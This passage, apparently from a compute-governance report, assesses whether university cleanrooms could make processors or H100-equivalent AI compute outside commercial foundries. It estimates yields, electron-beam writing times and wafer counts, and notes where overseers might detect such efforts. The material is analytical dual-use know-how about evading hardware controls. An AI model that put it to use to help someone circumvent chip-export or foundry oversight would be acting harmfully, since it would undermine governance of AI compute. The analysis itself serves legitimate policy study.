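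A finer process makes the chip smaller, so a larger share of the chips work. The KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm runs a CMOS line with 1-micrometre gates and three layers of metal, which is mid-1980s technology. KTH says it can fit about 2,500 simple logic gates, or roughly 10,000 transistors, in a square millimetre. At that density, 29,000 transistors would take up about 3 square millimetres, or perhaps 6 with wiring and unused space. About three quarters of chips of the larger size would work even at 5 defects per square centimetre. At least for a chip this simple, a modest reduction in feature size can therefore improve yield as much as a much cleaner room.

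RIT's largest reported circuit has 2,000 transistors, and an 8086 would need more than fourteen times as many. Intel designed the 8086 for NMOS, so it would also have to be redesigned for CMOS, which would take more transistors. Many of the controllers in locks and machines are simpler than an 8086, and even a very bad batch might supply a few dozen substitutes for them. AI accelerators are far more complex than any of these chips.

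### Why a real run would give fewer

The yield formula counts only small random defects, but whole wafers can also fail. If an operator etches one layer for too long, or a furnace runs too hot, every transistor on the wafer may miss its specification, however clean the room was. If half the wafers in a lot failed this way, the lot would yield 460 chips instead of 920. A furnace error could easily ruin the whole lot, because all its wafers usually go through the furnace together.

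Fuller and Hirschman examined several years of data from RIT's student factory and found that none of its processes had a Cpk above 1. Cpk measures how well the natural spread of a result, such as the thickness of a film, fits within its required limits. It equals 1 when the nearest limit is three standard deviations from the average. If the average is centred between the limits, a step with a Cpk of 1 misses them about once in 370 times, and a step with a Cpk of 0.5 misses them about once in seven.

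At Berkeley, Rodriguez measured silicon lines designed to be 2 micrometres wide on six dies from a single wafer. The lines were between 1.79 and 1.88 micrometres wide, and the electrical resistance of the silicon film varied by about 11% from the lowest die to the highest. A circuit may still work despite such variation, but the width of the gate line sets how much current a transistor can carry, so some chips on the wafer will be slower than others, and a designer has to allow for the slowest.

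KTH had a similar difficulty with speed. In a presentation, KTH (2019) reported that its 87-stage ring oscillators ran at 15 to 19 megahertz, while a computer model predicted 22. At the time, the university still listed a reproducible and predictable process as one of its aims. A processor designed with the same model would have had to run well below its intended speed to prevent signals from sometimes arriving too late.

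Shared equipment is another cause of failures, particularly when some users work with metals that damage transistors. Gold is among the worst because it spreads quickly through hot silicon and makes transistors leak current. A furnace that has held one contaminated wafer can pass the gold to the next. Shulaker and Park, in *A quick turnaround device process*, therefore planned separate clean and gold-contaminated flows when they redesigned Stanford's chip-making course. They also set a target yield of more than 99.9999%, apparently for individual devices. If each of a chip's 29,000 transistors has a 99.9999% chance of working, about 97% of chips are good, compared with fewer than 6% if the chance is 99.99%.

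A university can solve much of this by giving CMOS its own room. MIT once listed a 1.25-micrometre CMOS baseline in a Class 10 cleanroom and kept flexible research in a separate Class 100 one. The class is the maximum number of particles, half a micrometre or larger, allowed in a cubic foot of air. RIT's cleanroom is Class 1000, so it allows a hundred times as many as MIT's CMOS room. Dust matters less for large features, since a half-micrometre speck that would cut a modern wire in two may not harm one 4 micrometres wide. But a separate room costs money, and NIST decided that a dedicated CMOS path was poor value.

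Fuller and Hirschman describe a factory in which "the operators, equipment, and processes are constantly changing". A student who learns how a particular etcher behaves will usually graduate within a few years, and the next student has to learn it again.

Outsiders who arrive without a process have an even harder time. In 2017 a member of LibreSilicon, a group of open-source hardware developers, found a cleanroom to rent at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). The group wanted a 1-micrometre CMOS process that anyone could copy, ideally one simple enough for a home laboratory. In their 2018 talk *LibreSilicon*, leviathanch, chipforge and foshardware reported that two members had qualified to work in the cleanroom and that they were processing their first test wafer. LibreSilicon's *Libre Silicon* puts the rent at $51,000 a year. HKUST's *Baseline* says the university's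 standard runs should give users a starting point for their projects, but it lists the CMOS report as "Coming Soon".

LibreSilicon matters for oversight even though its progress was slow. Its members said openly that they wanted to break the "microchip monopoly", and a university rented them the tools. They intended to publish their process and make it portable between factories. If a group like this succeeds, later users can skip most of the trial and error, and the cost of a first working chip falls for everyone, including people with worse motives.

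None of these problems is permanent. RIT's students brought several of their processes above a Cpk of 1 by tracking results statistically, controlling the factory with computers and training people to look for the causes of errors. Landgren and Nordell (2021) write in *Electrum Laboratory Strategy 2027* that KTH's shared laboratory operates "at industrial level yield" and is suitable for small-scale production. The claim covers the whole laboratory, which also makes lasers and power devices, so it shouldn't be read as a figure for CMOS. They also made it in a strategy paper, where they had every reason to present the laboratory well. But about half of the laboratory's use is commercial, and companies would be unlikely to keep paying for a process that rarely worked. KTH puts a full CMOS run at more than 40 steps and about three months, so even on a well-managed line, staff get only a few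 chances a year to learn from their mistakes.

### Testing, packaging and the foundry alternative

Each die on a finished wafer has to be tested to find out whether it works. Berkeley's automatic prober touched ten metal pads at a time and measured simple properties such as resistance. An 8086 has 40 pins, and testing one means feeding it a long series of instructions and checking every result. Someone has to write that test and build the equipment to run it. If an operator then spent a minute on each die, testing the 4,770 dies in a ten-wafer lot would take about 80 hours.

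The good dies still need packages. A technician cuts up the wafer, glues each die to a base and attaches a fine wire to each of its 40 contacts. At an assumed ten minutes a chip, 920 chips would take about another 150 hours, which is tedious but feasible for a small team. Someone who needed only 20 chips could finish in a day, so testing and packaging limit how many chips people can make more than whether they can make any.

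For most people who want a chip made, though, a university line is a poor choice. CNX Software's *wafer.space lets you design your custom silicon just for $7 per die* (2025) describes a service that makes 1,000 copies of a customer's design at a commercial foundry for about $7 each. Each chip is nearly 20 square millimetres and is made on a 0.18-micrometre process with five metal layers. The order costs about a seventh of what LibreSilicon paid for a year in a cleanroom, and the process is some 15 years more advanced than LibreSilicon's.

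Universities increasingly make the same choice for teaching. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a European programme that sent its first joint design to a commercial 22-nanometre process. Separately, the Technical University of Denmark used a 130-nanometre foundry process for a chip that students designed in an introductory course in spring 2026. These students learn to design chips without entering a cleanroom.

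Cheap foundry access therefore keeps ordinary chip-making off university lines, which are left mostly to students learning fabrication and researchers who need an unusual material or device. A rule that made foundries refuse certain designs, or add a check to them, would change this. People whose designs the foundries refused would be the first to have a strong reason to accept a month in a shared cleanroom and a 19% yield.

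## Processors built to test new transistor materials

The largest circuit reported from Rochester's student line is too small to be a processor like the 8086. Researchers at MIT and at Fudan University in Shanghai have made complete programmable processors to test whether carbon nanotubes or atomically thin crystals could replace silicon in future chips. A processor is a demanding test of a new transistor material because thousands of transistors have to work together. These projects are also good evidence of what a university can make itself, though they show much less about how often it could do it again.

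### MIT's carbon-nanotube processor

A carbon nanotube is a cylinder of carbon with a wall one atom thick and a diameter of one to two nanometres. Most nanotubes are semiconductors, so a gate can switch the current through them on and off as it does in silicon. *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues, 2019) describes RV16X-NANO, a processor with 14,702 nanotube transistors. Most of the team worked at MIT, and three worked at Analog Devices, a commercial chip-maker that helped pay for the project.

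RV16X-NANO handles data 16 bits at a time. It uses RISC-V, an open set of instructions that anyone can build a processor around without buying a licence. The team simplified the standard design by cutting its registers (small internal stores) from 16 to four, and kept the main memory on a separate chip. The processor printed "Hello, world! I am RV16XNano, made from CNTs" and correctly carried out all 31 instructions in its set.

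The processor's features were about 1 micrometre in size, which industry reached in the mid-1980s. The process had more than 100 steps and five layers of metal, compared with two at Rochester. Each 150-millimetre wafer held 32 dies. The processor's core took up about 48 square millimetres, which made it larger than Intel's 8086, although it had half as many transistors.

The team ran the chip at 10 kilohertz, the limit of their test equipment. Their design software predicted a maximum of 1.19 megahertz, about a quarter of the 8086's original speed. The test confirmed that the logic was right, but not that the chip could reach its predicted speed. KTH's silicon circuits ran slower than their computer model predicted, so this prediction may also be too high.

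Christian Lau, then a graduate student at MIT, made all the wafers and packaged the chips. The article mentions no outside fabricator, so MIT apparently did every step from the blank wafer onwards. Engineers at Analog Devices contributed to the architecture and system design. The team used a purified nanotube solution similar to one that the company NanoIntegris sells.

The process also does not need an ion implanter, because a coating dopes the nanotubes. A group working with nanotubes can therefore skip the step that Notre Dame and Stanford outsourced, so one fewer vendor might see what the group is making.

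### Clumps, doping and metallic tubes

Nanotubes tend to form thick clumps in the solution and land on the wafer that way, ruining transistors and contaminating everything nearby. The team first treated the wafer so that nanotubes would stick to it. After depositing them, they added a layer of a standard polymer, baked it at about 200 °C and applied ultrasound to the wafer in a solvent. This removed the polymer and the clumps, while a residue one atom thick held the single nanotubes in place. The method, named RINSE, reduced the number of clumps by a factor of more than 250.

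CMOS uses n-type and p-type transistors. The n-type, which conducts with electrons, is harder to make from nanotubes. Earlier methods used either metals that react with air or salts that chip factories prohibit. The MIT team's method, MIXED, uses titanium contacts and a hafnium oxide coating for n-type transistors, and platinum contacts and a silicon dioxide coating for p-type transistors.

*A Manufacturing Methodology for Carbon Nanotube-based Digital Systems* (Lau, 2022) explains how to tune the hafnium coating. The deposition machine alternates pulses of a hafnium compound and water, and more hafnium pulses make the nanotubes more strongly n-type. Raising the ratio of hafnium to water pulses from 1:1 to 4:1 increased the coating's hafnium content only from 34.9% to 38.1%, but it lowered the average threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor turns on, from 0.40 to 0.12 volts.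 Lau processed two wafers separately with the same recipe, and their average thresholds were 0.32 and 0.35 volts. This suggests that the process may be repeatable, although two wafers are a small sample.

About a third of the nanotubes in a typical batch are metallic, which means that a transistor's gate can't turn them off. Purification reduces that share to about 0.01%, but a circuit with a million logic gates would normally need a batch 10,000 times purer.

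The team solved this problem through circuit design instead. They found that a metallic nanotube does more harm in some pairs of connected gates than in others. Using measurements from 2,000 real transistors, they calculated how a million pairs would behave. More than 99.99% of the pairs with two gates of the same kind could pass a signal correctly, compared with about 97% of the pairs in one mixed combination. Their method, DREAM, keeps the vulnerable combinations out of the circuit. It increases energy use and delay by at most 10% each, and area by at most 20%.

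### How many of the chips worked

Hills and colleagues report yields for test circuits but not the number of working processors. On the best test die, all 14,400 logic gates worked. Those gates contained 57,600 transistors, nearly four times as many as the processor has.

At the usual 95% confidence level, 57,600 transistors without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 19,000. That rate would give a processor yield of about 47%, so the true yield could be anywhere from there to nearly 100%, assuming that the test die was typical and that nothing else went wrong. If that die was the best of several, the true yield could be much lower. The team counted a gate as working if its output covered more than 70% of the supply voltage. A gate that only just passes might still cause trouble in a processor, where a signal may have to go through 86 stages in a row.

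The working processor is even weaker evidence of yield, because the demonstration alone doesn't show whether 1% or 90% of the chips worked. Ten wafers would give the team 320 attempts, and at a 1% yield they would have a 96% chance of getting at least one working chip. One good chip is usually enough for a scientific article, and researchers naturally photograph and test the best one they have.

RV16X-NANO is much stronger evidence that university cleanrooms can make complex chips. One graduate student took wafers through more than 100 steps in a difficult material to make a general-purpose processor. A group with that skill could probably make silicon circuits with features of a similar size, though it would also need high-temperature furnaces and implanted wafers. Silicon would be the obvious choice for anyone trying to make a substitute controller, because silicon circuits are faster,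 denser and much better understood.

### Moving the nanotube process to foundries

The move to industry began before the article appeared. In July 2019 Max Shulaker, who led the MIT group, held up a wafer at a meeting of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to StatNano (2019), a foundry had finished the wafer the previous Friday, and its chips had a layer of nanotube transistors and a layer of memory cells, one above the other.

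In 2020 the group reported making nanotube transistors on 200-millimetre wafers at Analog Devices and at SkyWater, a US foundry. MIT News' *Carbon nanotube transistors make the leap from lab to factory floor* says that the laboratory method left each wafer in the nanotube solution for up to 48 hours, and that the researchers cut this to 150 seconds by drying the wafer at intervals. They also had to meet the factories' strict limits on chemicals and contaminants.

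The team also compromised on performance. Perfectly aligned nanotubes might be ten times better than silicon on a combined measure of speed and energy use, but nobody had a practical way to lay them down in a factory. In *Fabrication of carbon nanotube field-effect transistors in commercial silicon manufacturing facilities*, a team member explains that they settled for randomly arranged nanotubes and perhaps a fivefold gain. The article also says that many challenges remained before nanotubes could meet the yield and performance requirements of a high-performance computer.

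Hills and colleagues had presented their process as compatible with existing silicon factories, but adapting it took years of further work. Yu (2024), in *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, developed a new way to make the metal contacts. The original chips used lift-off, in which metal covers a patterned resist and a solvent then removes the resist along with the unwanted metal. Yu's process avoids lift-off and fits SkyWater's 90-nanometre line, so it is also much finer than the MIT process.

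Durability has also been a problem. Lau saw negligible change in coated transistors after 30 days in air. But in *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, Yu, Srimani and Shulaker (2024) found that the threshold voltage of foundry-made transistors with a different coating shifted by about 450 millivolts in 90 days. That could easily stop a circuit from working if its supply is only one or two volts. Adding a layer of silicon nitride reduced the shift to about 54 millivolts.

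The transistors also change with use. With a constant 1.2 volts on the gate at 125 °C, the threshold voltage shifted by 100 millivolts in about a tenth of a second. When Yu and colleagues applied the voltage in pulses, for 20% of the time, the transistors lasted more than 10,000 times longer. At the low end of the estimate, that is still only about 17 minutes of accumulated stress. The test was deliberately harsh, but a controller in a lock or a vehicle has to work for years, and running a program once in a laboratory is little evidence that a chip can do that.

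The latest foundry result is a chip that engineers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT presented in December 2025. SkyWater made it entirely at its factory in Minnesota. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) describes nanotube transistors and memory cells on top of ordinary silicon circuits. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) says the prototype performed about four times as well as comparable flat chips. Simulations of taller versions showed a twelvefold gain. The conference abstract gives no yield.

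In 2019 Shulaker told MIT News that all-nanotube chips could be on sale in fewer than five years (*MIT engineers build advanced microprocessor out of carbon nanotubes*). The 2025 chip was still a prototype, and its nanotubes worked alongside silicon rather than replacing it. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of the field, calls the foundry work the most compelling economic evidence for nanotubes. It also lists what foundries still need, including transistors that match each other from −40 to 125 °C and enclosed equipment to protect workers from the nanotubes.

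This transfer is fairly reassuring for an overseer. As soon as the people who know the process best wanted larger wafers and faster production, they took it to a commercial foundry, where a rule on chip factories would apply.

### Processors made from atomically thin crystals

Molybdenum disulphide forms sheets three atoms thick, which makes it easier for a transistor's gate to control the current. Until 2025 the largest digital circuit in a material of this kind had 115 transistors. The Vienna University of Technology made it in 2017, according to Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site. In April 2025, after five years of work, Fudan University announced WUJI, a processor with 5,900 transistors.

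According to Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025), WUJI uses 32-bit RISC-V instructions but does its arithmetic one bit at a time, which saves transistors but makes it slower. All its transistors are n-type, with channels 3 micrometres long, which makes them close in size to the 8086's. At 1 kilohertz, the chip added 25 to 1946, then 53 to the result. It could probably have run somewhat faster, since Zhang and Li (2025), in *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform*, give a delay of 171 microseconds on its longest path, which would allow almost 6 kilohertz.

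The Fudan team built the circuits in its own laboratory but bought most of its wafers from Shenzhen Six Carbon Technology with the molybdenum disulphide already on them. An overseer might learn something from such a supplier's orders, though a group making single transistors or sensors would presumably buy the same wafers.

Penn State announced a different kind of computer two months later. It uses molybdenum disulphide for the n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for the p-type, so it is true CMOS. It has only one instruction, which it repeats with different data. Given enough memory, such a machine can in principle run any program, but even simple tasks take many steps. van Gerven (2025) reports in *World's first 2D-material CMOS computer makes debut* that it ran at up to 25 kilohertz on less than 3 volts.

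Particle.news' *Penn State Builds First Computer Made Entirely from 2D Materials* says the researchers grew large sheets of both materials and tuned more than 1,000 transistors. It is unclear how many of those are in the computer. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers credited a crystal-growing centre at Penn State with providing facilities and tools, so the university probably did more of the work itself than Fudan did. Nanotubes were at a similar stage in 2013, when researchers built a one-instruction computer from 178 nanotube transistors, six years before RV16X-NANO.

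### What Fudan's yields imply

Fudan published more about its failures than MIT did. In its tests, 99.92% of individual transistors worked, as did 99.77% of inverters, the simplest logic gates. But only 7% of the team's 64-bit registers, which have 1,152 transistors each, worked. The researchers blamed unstable tools and a cleanroom dirtier than an industrial one.

The rough estimates below apply each of these figures to the whole processor. They assume that failures are independent, that an inverter has two transistors and that all 5,900 of WUJI's transistors have to work. Each wafer held 24 processors.

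| Yield used for the estimate | Share of processors that would work | Wafers needed for one working processor |
|---|---|---|
| 99.92% of transistors | 0.9% | About 5 |
| 99.77% of inverters | 0.1% | About 37 |
| 7% of 1,152-transistor registers | 0.0001% | About 34,000 |

The registers are the closest of the three to a real circuit, but the team obviously didn't make 34,000 wafers. Failures may have clustered, leaving a few dies with almost none. The registers may have been harder to make than the rest of the processor, or come from worse wafers. A chip can also add two pairs of numbers correctly even if some of its transistors don't work, because a short test doesn't use all of them. All of these explanations are plausible, and in most of them the published chip was much better than the average one.

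A yield like this would rule out even a small production run. If one processor in a thousand worked, making 100 good ones, each with a clock speed of a few kilohertz, would take more than 4,000 wafers, about eight years' output from Rochester's student factory at its 1995 rate.

Fudan's later work has moved closer to industry, as MIT's did. The university's *Breakthrough in 2D flash chip achieved* (2025) describes a memory chip that joins an atomically thin storage layer to mature silicon CMOS. The new material only has to store data, while the silicon does what it already does well.

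WUJI may also be moving from the laboratory into production. *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (China Daily, January 2026) reported that China had launched a demonstration line for it in Shanghai's Pudong district, with full-scale production due to begin by June. That date is only a plan, and a processor that runs at 1 kilohertz would have few buyers without large improvements. But the line's operators have to count the working chips on every wafer, so evidence of whether anyone can make WUJI repeatedly is more likely to come from Pudong than from the university.

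## An AI accelerator as the test of capacity

MIT's nanotube processor has 14,702 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion on a single 814-square-millimetre die (NVIDIA, 2022). TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes the die with its 4N process, and five stacks of fast memory sit beside it in the same package. The chip can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the rate people mean by one H100-equivalent.

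A cleanroom that managed to copy an H100 would still be years behind NVIDIA's best product. Rubin, two generations newer, joins two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one go. Together they have 336 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA. 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that by December 2026 the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks of Rubin chips a month, or about 72,000 chips.

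A university could try to match an H100 by copying the chip, which would test how complex a device it can make, or by building the same computing power out of many simple chips, which would test how many it can make.

### Drawing one layer with an electron beam

Line width is not the main obstacle to copying an H100. The chip's finest lines are roughly 14 nanometres wide, despite the "4" in the name of its process, and many universities can draw narrower ones with an electron-beam writer. A catalogue that NNCI compiled in 2021–22 includes machines at Harvard, Cornell and Georgia Tech with minimum features of 5 or 6 nanometres.

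The writer focuses electrons into a spot a few nanometres across and steps it over the resist, pausing at each point until enough electrons have landed. The dose is the electric charge that the resist needs per unit of area. It depends on the beam's current and the length of each pause, as Greibe (2015), in *E-beam Lithography @ DTU Danchip*, explains. The writing time is therefore

T = Q × A / I

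where Q is the dose, A the area that the beam has to expose and I the current.

Suppose the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the pattern covers 30% of an H100-sized die and the beam current is 1 nanoampere. The exposed area is 2.44 square centimetres, which needs 244 microcoulombs. Exposing one layer of one die therefore takes about 244,000 seconds, or 2.8 days.

The assumed dose may be too low. A process sheet from Georgia Tech lists doses of 250 to 400 microcoulombs per square centimetre for holes 50 to 100 nanometres wide, with a beam current of 2 nanoamperes. At those settings a layer would take 3.5 to 5.7 days, though small isolated holes usually need a higher dose than dense patterns.

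Using a stronger current than the one assumed would not bring the writing time below 27 hours at the 5-nanometre shot spacing Georgia Tech used. Georgia Tech's writer goes up to 100 nanoamperes, which would cut the time to 41 minutes if current were the only limit, and one at Harvard reaches 1,000. But a stronger beam makes a wider spot, and a writer can only move its spot a limited number of times a second. The fastest machines in the NNCI catalogue manage 100 million moves a second, and at 5-nanometre spacing the exposed area contains almost 10 trillion points.

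Purdue's *JEOL JBX-8100FS E-Beam Writer* gives users who hit this speed limit two options, raising the dose or spacing the shots further apart, but recommends neither. In the example, making full use of 100 nanoamperes would require shots 32 nanometres apart, more than twice the width of the finest lines.

| Case | Time for one layer of one H100-sized die |
|---|---|
| 100 µC/cm² at 1 nA | 2.8 days |
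| Georgia Tech's doses at 2 nA | 3.5 to 5.7 days |
| 100 nA, ignoring the limit on spot movements | 41 minutes |
| Shots 5 nm apart, 100 million a second, any current | At least 27 hours |
| Ten times the basic speed, as for a new multi-column writer | About 7 hours |
| Mapper's 65,000-beam machine, for 28-nanometre chips | About 1 minute |

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63 such dies. At 2.8 days per die, the electron beam would take about six months to print one layer of the wafer. A factory's optical machine prints a whole layer in about 15 seconds, according to *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?*, so the electron beam is about a million times slower.

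### Writers with more beams

In the 1990s the engineer Donald Tennant surveyed many kinds of lithography and found that their speed falls with the fifth power of their resolution, so lines half as wide take 32 times as long to write. *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* offers an explanation. Halving the line width means writing four times as many points in the same area. Each point also takes eight times as long, because it holds only an eighth as much resist but needs the same number of chemical changes. With fewer changes, some points would fail by chance. Optical machines escaped the trend for decades, partly because they print about 100 billion points at once.

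Adding more beams would speed up writing. National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan has ordered a Multibeam writer, for delivery in 2027, that can have about 18 electron-beam columns working in parallel. LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* reports resolution down to about 30 nanometres and ten times the productivity of a single-beam machine. If Tennant's trend held, going from 30 to 14 nanometres would make the writer about 45 times slower, which would more than cancel the tenfold gain. Multibeam is not aiming the machine at the most advanced processors. The University of Connecticut and the company SecureFoundry have described a similar machine for prototypes and small production runs. *Rapid Nanofabrication with Maskless Multi-Electron Beam Direct Write System*, by Emanuel, Choi and colleagues, calls it high-throughput but gives no figure.

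The fastest published machine is much more capable. It has 65,000 beams, and the Dutch company Mapper installed it at CEA-Leti, a French research institute. *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (2019) gives its speed as one 300-millimetre wafer an hour, at resolutions good enough for 28-nanometre chips. Steggemann (2018), in slides for a workshop at the institute, put the output at more than 450 wafers a month and the finest logic at 40 nanometres. Either way, beam time would no longer be the main obstacle to making a few hundred large chips. But Mapper went bankrupt in December 2018, and nobody has put a comparable machine into general use at universities. An overseer should still note any sale of one, because such a machine would remove what is currently the main limit on making chips with fine features in large numbers.

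### Alignment, layers and defects

An H100 needs roughly 80 printed layers, and each must align with the ones beneath it to within a few nanometres. The best alignment accuracy in the NNCI catalogue is 11 nanometres, at Cornell, and 20 to 35 nanometres is more common. A wire 14 nanometres wide that lands 11 nanometres off target will mostly miss the contact below it.

The same problem arises within a layer. Most of the writers can draw a square only about a millimetre across before the stage has to move, so a die of 814 square millimetres needs about 800 squares. Neighbouring squares are out of line by 10 nanometres on the best machines and by 30 or 40 on many others. A single transistor can sit in the middle of one square, but a large processor needs millions of wires that cross the edges.

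Factories avoid much of this with extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints a large area at once with light of very short wavelength. LaPedus puts the price at $180 million a machine, about three times the value of all the tools and support systems in NIST's NanoFab.

A flow of this kind has around 1,000 operations. If each succeeded 99% of the time, about one wafer in 23,000 would get through.

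Defects would then ruin nearly all the dies on the surviving wafers. An H100-sized die would have eight defects on average at 1 defect per square centimetre, the more favourable of the two main assumptions behind the estimates for Rochester's line. At that density, the simple yield formula gives one good die in about 3,400. At 5 defects per square centimetre, it gives effectively none. Even these densities may be too low, since dust does more damage to finer circuit lines.

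Nvidia can switch off faulty processing blocks in the H100 because the full design has 144 and the versions it sells use only 132 or 114. If half the die consisted of blocks that could fail without ruining the chip, the yield at 1 defect per square centimetre would rise to about 1.7%. But even if only 20 of the 80 layers required the electron beam, each die would still take 57 days to write at the basic rate, so one working die would require about nine years of beam time.

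### Memory and packaging

The H100's 80 gigabytes of memory contain about 640 billion cells, each with a transistor and a tiny capacitor. The memory is therefore an even larger manufacturing job than the processor and needs a different process flow. No university line described so far makes comparable memory.

A university could try to buy the stacks instead. Very few companies make them, and 박 names Samsung and SK Hynix as the suppliers for Rubin, which uses eight stacks per chip. A supplier would presumably notice an order from a customer with no known accelerator. Ordinary computer memory is easy to buy without attracting attention, but a typical desktop moves data to and from memory at about a thirtieth of the speed of an H100.

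Packaging would be difficult too. According to Yole Group, the H100 and its memory sit on a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring that connects them. The memory alone has 5,120 data connections. The contacts are too close together for ordinary wires, and even if they weren't, attaching that many would take a technician 21 hours at the rate assumed earlier for a simple processor (40 wires in ten minutes). Some universities could probably print the interposer's wiring, which is much coarser than the processor's, but joining every contact without a fault would still take specialised machines and a lot of practice.

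### Building the same computing power from simple chips

The alternative is to give up on copying the H100 and make a very large number of chips that universities can already make, or nearly so. Most of an AI model's arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Suppose a circuit that does this takes 5,000 transistors, which is a lean design for 16-bit numbers. A die with 29,000 transistors, like Intel's 8086, then has room for 5.8 such circuits. The number of chips needed is

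N = R / (2 × f × M / m)

where R is the target rate, f the clock speed, M the number of transistors per die and m the number per multiply-add circuit. The 2 is there because engineers count a multiply-add as two operations.

At 10 megahertz, each chip does 116 million operations a second, so matching one H100's 989 trillion takes about 8.5 million chips. At 343 good dies per 150-millimetre wafer, the earlier estimate for 1 defect per square centimetre, that is about 25,000 wafers. Rochester's student factory, at its 1995 rate of 500 wafers a year, would need about 50 years to make them.

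The machine would also need far more power than an H100. If each chip drew half a watt, which is plausible for an 8086-sized CMOS chip at this speed, the whole machine would draw 4.3 megawatts, about 6,000 times the H100's maximum of 700 watts (HotHardware, *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, three days of electricity for the machine would cost about as much as one H100.

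Packaging 8.5 million chips at ten minutes each would take about 700 years of full-time work, though nobody would do this by hand. Connecting the chips is a more basic problem. The 5.8 circuits on a chip could take in 186 bits of new data each clock cycle, but the 8086's package has only 40 pins. Designers can ease this bottleneck by having each chip reuse data and pass it to its neighbours, which works well for large, regular calculations but badly for most others.

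### Which assumptions matter most

A perfect yield would make little difference and still require about 18,000 wafers, because each wafer holds only 477 whole dies and the estimate already counts 343 of them as good. A worse yield would matter more, raising the number to about 93,000 wafers at 5 defects per square centimetre.

Feature size matters far more than yield. Halving every dimension of a transistor lets four times as many fit in the same area and makes each switch about twice as fast, so a wafer provides about eight times the computing power. Industry followed this rule fairly closely until the mid-2000s. The figures below are scaled by this rule from the estimate of 25,000 wafers for features of about 3 micrometres, assuming the same number of good dies per wafer.

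| Feature size | Wafers per H100-equivalent | University CMOS lines near this size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 µm | 25,000 | Berkeley, 1991 |
| 2 µm | 7,400 | Rochester; Berkeley, 1994 |
| 1 µm | 920 | KTH |
| 0.5 µm | 115 | Rochester, for test structures and development |
| 0.18 µm | 5 | None with a published full process; Shanghai Jiao Tong has a fine enough stepper |

In the last row, a university that could run a full 0.18-micrometre process well might match the arithmetic throughput of an H100 with a handful of wafers. Power consumption would also fall, to perhaps 30 kilowatts. A cleanroom's low output may therefore not be enough to stop it from producing the equivalent of an H100.

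But all these figures are too low for a usable machine, because they devote every transistor to arithmetic. At its clock speed of about 1.8 gigahertz, the H100 would be nearly 60 times as fast as it is if all of its 80 billion transistors belonged to 5,000-transistor multiply-add circuits. Many of its transistors instead store data, move it, control the work and handle other number formats. A machine with the same overheads would need about 300 wafers at 0.18 micrometres, and more than 50,000 at 1 micrometre.

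A chip built for a single purpose has less overhead. Google's first TPU, an accelerator that only runs already trained AI models, used about a quarter of its area for multiplying. If the same share of area went to multiplying, the 0.18-micrometre machine would need about 20 wafers and the 1-micrometre one about 3,700. Specialised design is therefore a serious objection to using the H100 as the template, but at the feature sizes that universities have published, the machine would still need thousands of wafers.

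Google had the TPU made on an older 28-nanometre process. It did 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so about 22 TPUs would match an H100 at 8 bits. Nvidia's A100, made at 7 nanometres, has almost a third of the H100's 16-bit speed. A substitute for the H100 therefore would not need TSMC's newest process, but it would still need transistors dozens of times smaller than those made on the published university lines. Research lines that handle 300-millimetre wafers come much closer to that size.

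### Low-precision and analogue designs

A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits in its inputs, so shorter numbers need far fewer transistors. If a 4-bit multiply-add circuit took 500 transistors instead of 5,000, ten times as many would fit on each die. But an H100 also runs about twice as fast with shorter numbers, doing about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the gain relative to an H100 would be only fivefold. That would cut the 25,000 wafers to 5,000.

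An even simpler design would store each weight (a number that the model learns in training) as a single bit. Each multiplication then becomes a choice between adding and subtracting. If we assume 100 transistors per circuit, the number of wafers drops to about 1,000. Models with such short weights exist, but they generally have to be trained to use them, and that training uses longer numbers. The chips would be useful to someone who already had a suitable model.

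Analogue chips, in which each weight is the electrical conductance of a memory cell, could save more. A voltage on the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. A column of 400 cells can thus do 400 multiply-adds at once without a digital multiplier.

The chip then has to convert each total back into digital form, which uses up most of the savings. Suppose half of an 8086-sized die holds a grid of 400 by 400 cells and the other half holds 29 converters of 500 transistors each, with every converter producing one result per microsecond. The chip would do about 23 billion operations a second, 200 times as many as the digital one. Matching one H100's 8-bit rate would take about 250 wafers.

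That estimate favours the analogue design. Five hundred transistors is very few for a converter, and every cell has to hold its value accurately even though transistors on the same wafer differ, as Berkeley's measurements showed. Reprogramming the cells is also slow, so the chips suit a fixed model much better than training. Still, the analogue design would help a line with coarse features more than any other design change, and it needs an unusual material in the memory cells, which research cleanrooms are good at working with.

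With these savings combined, a 1-micrometre line making 4-bit digital chips would need about 180 wafers by the same arithmetic, not counting storage and control. A line like Rochester's could make that many in a year, but this would take up a large part of the university's work for the year and produce the equivalent of one chip that cost $31,000 in 2025.

### Models that need less hardware

An H100-equivalent may be the wrong target, because small AI models can do useful work with much less computing power. A model with 1 billion weights needs about 2 billion operations to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so producing ten tokens a second takes 20 billion operations a second. About 170 dies of the 10-megahertz digital chips, half of one good wafer, could supply that.

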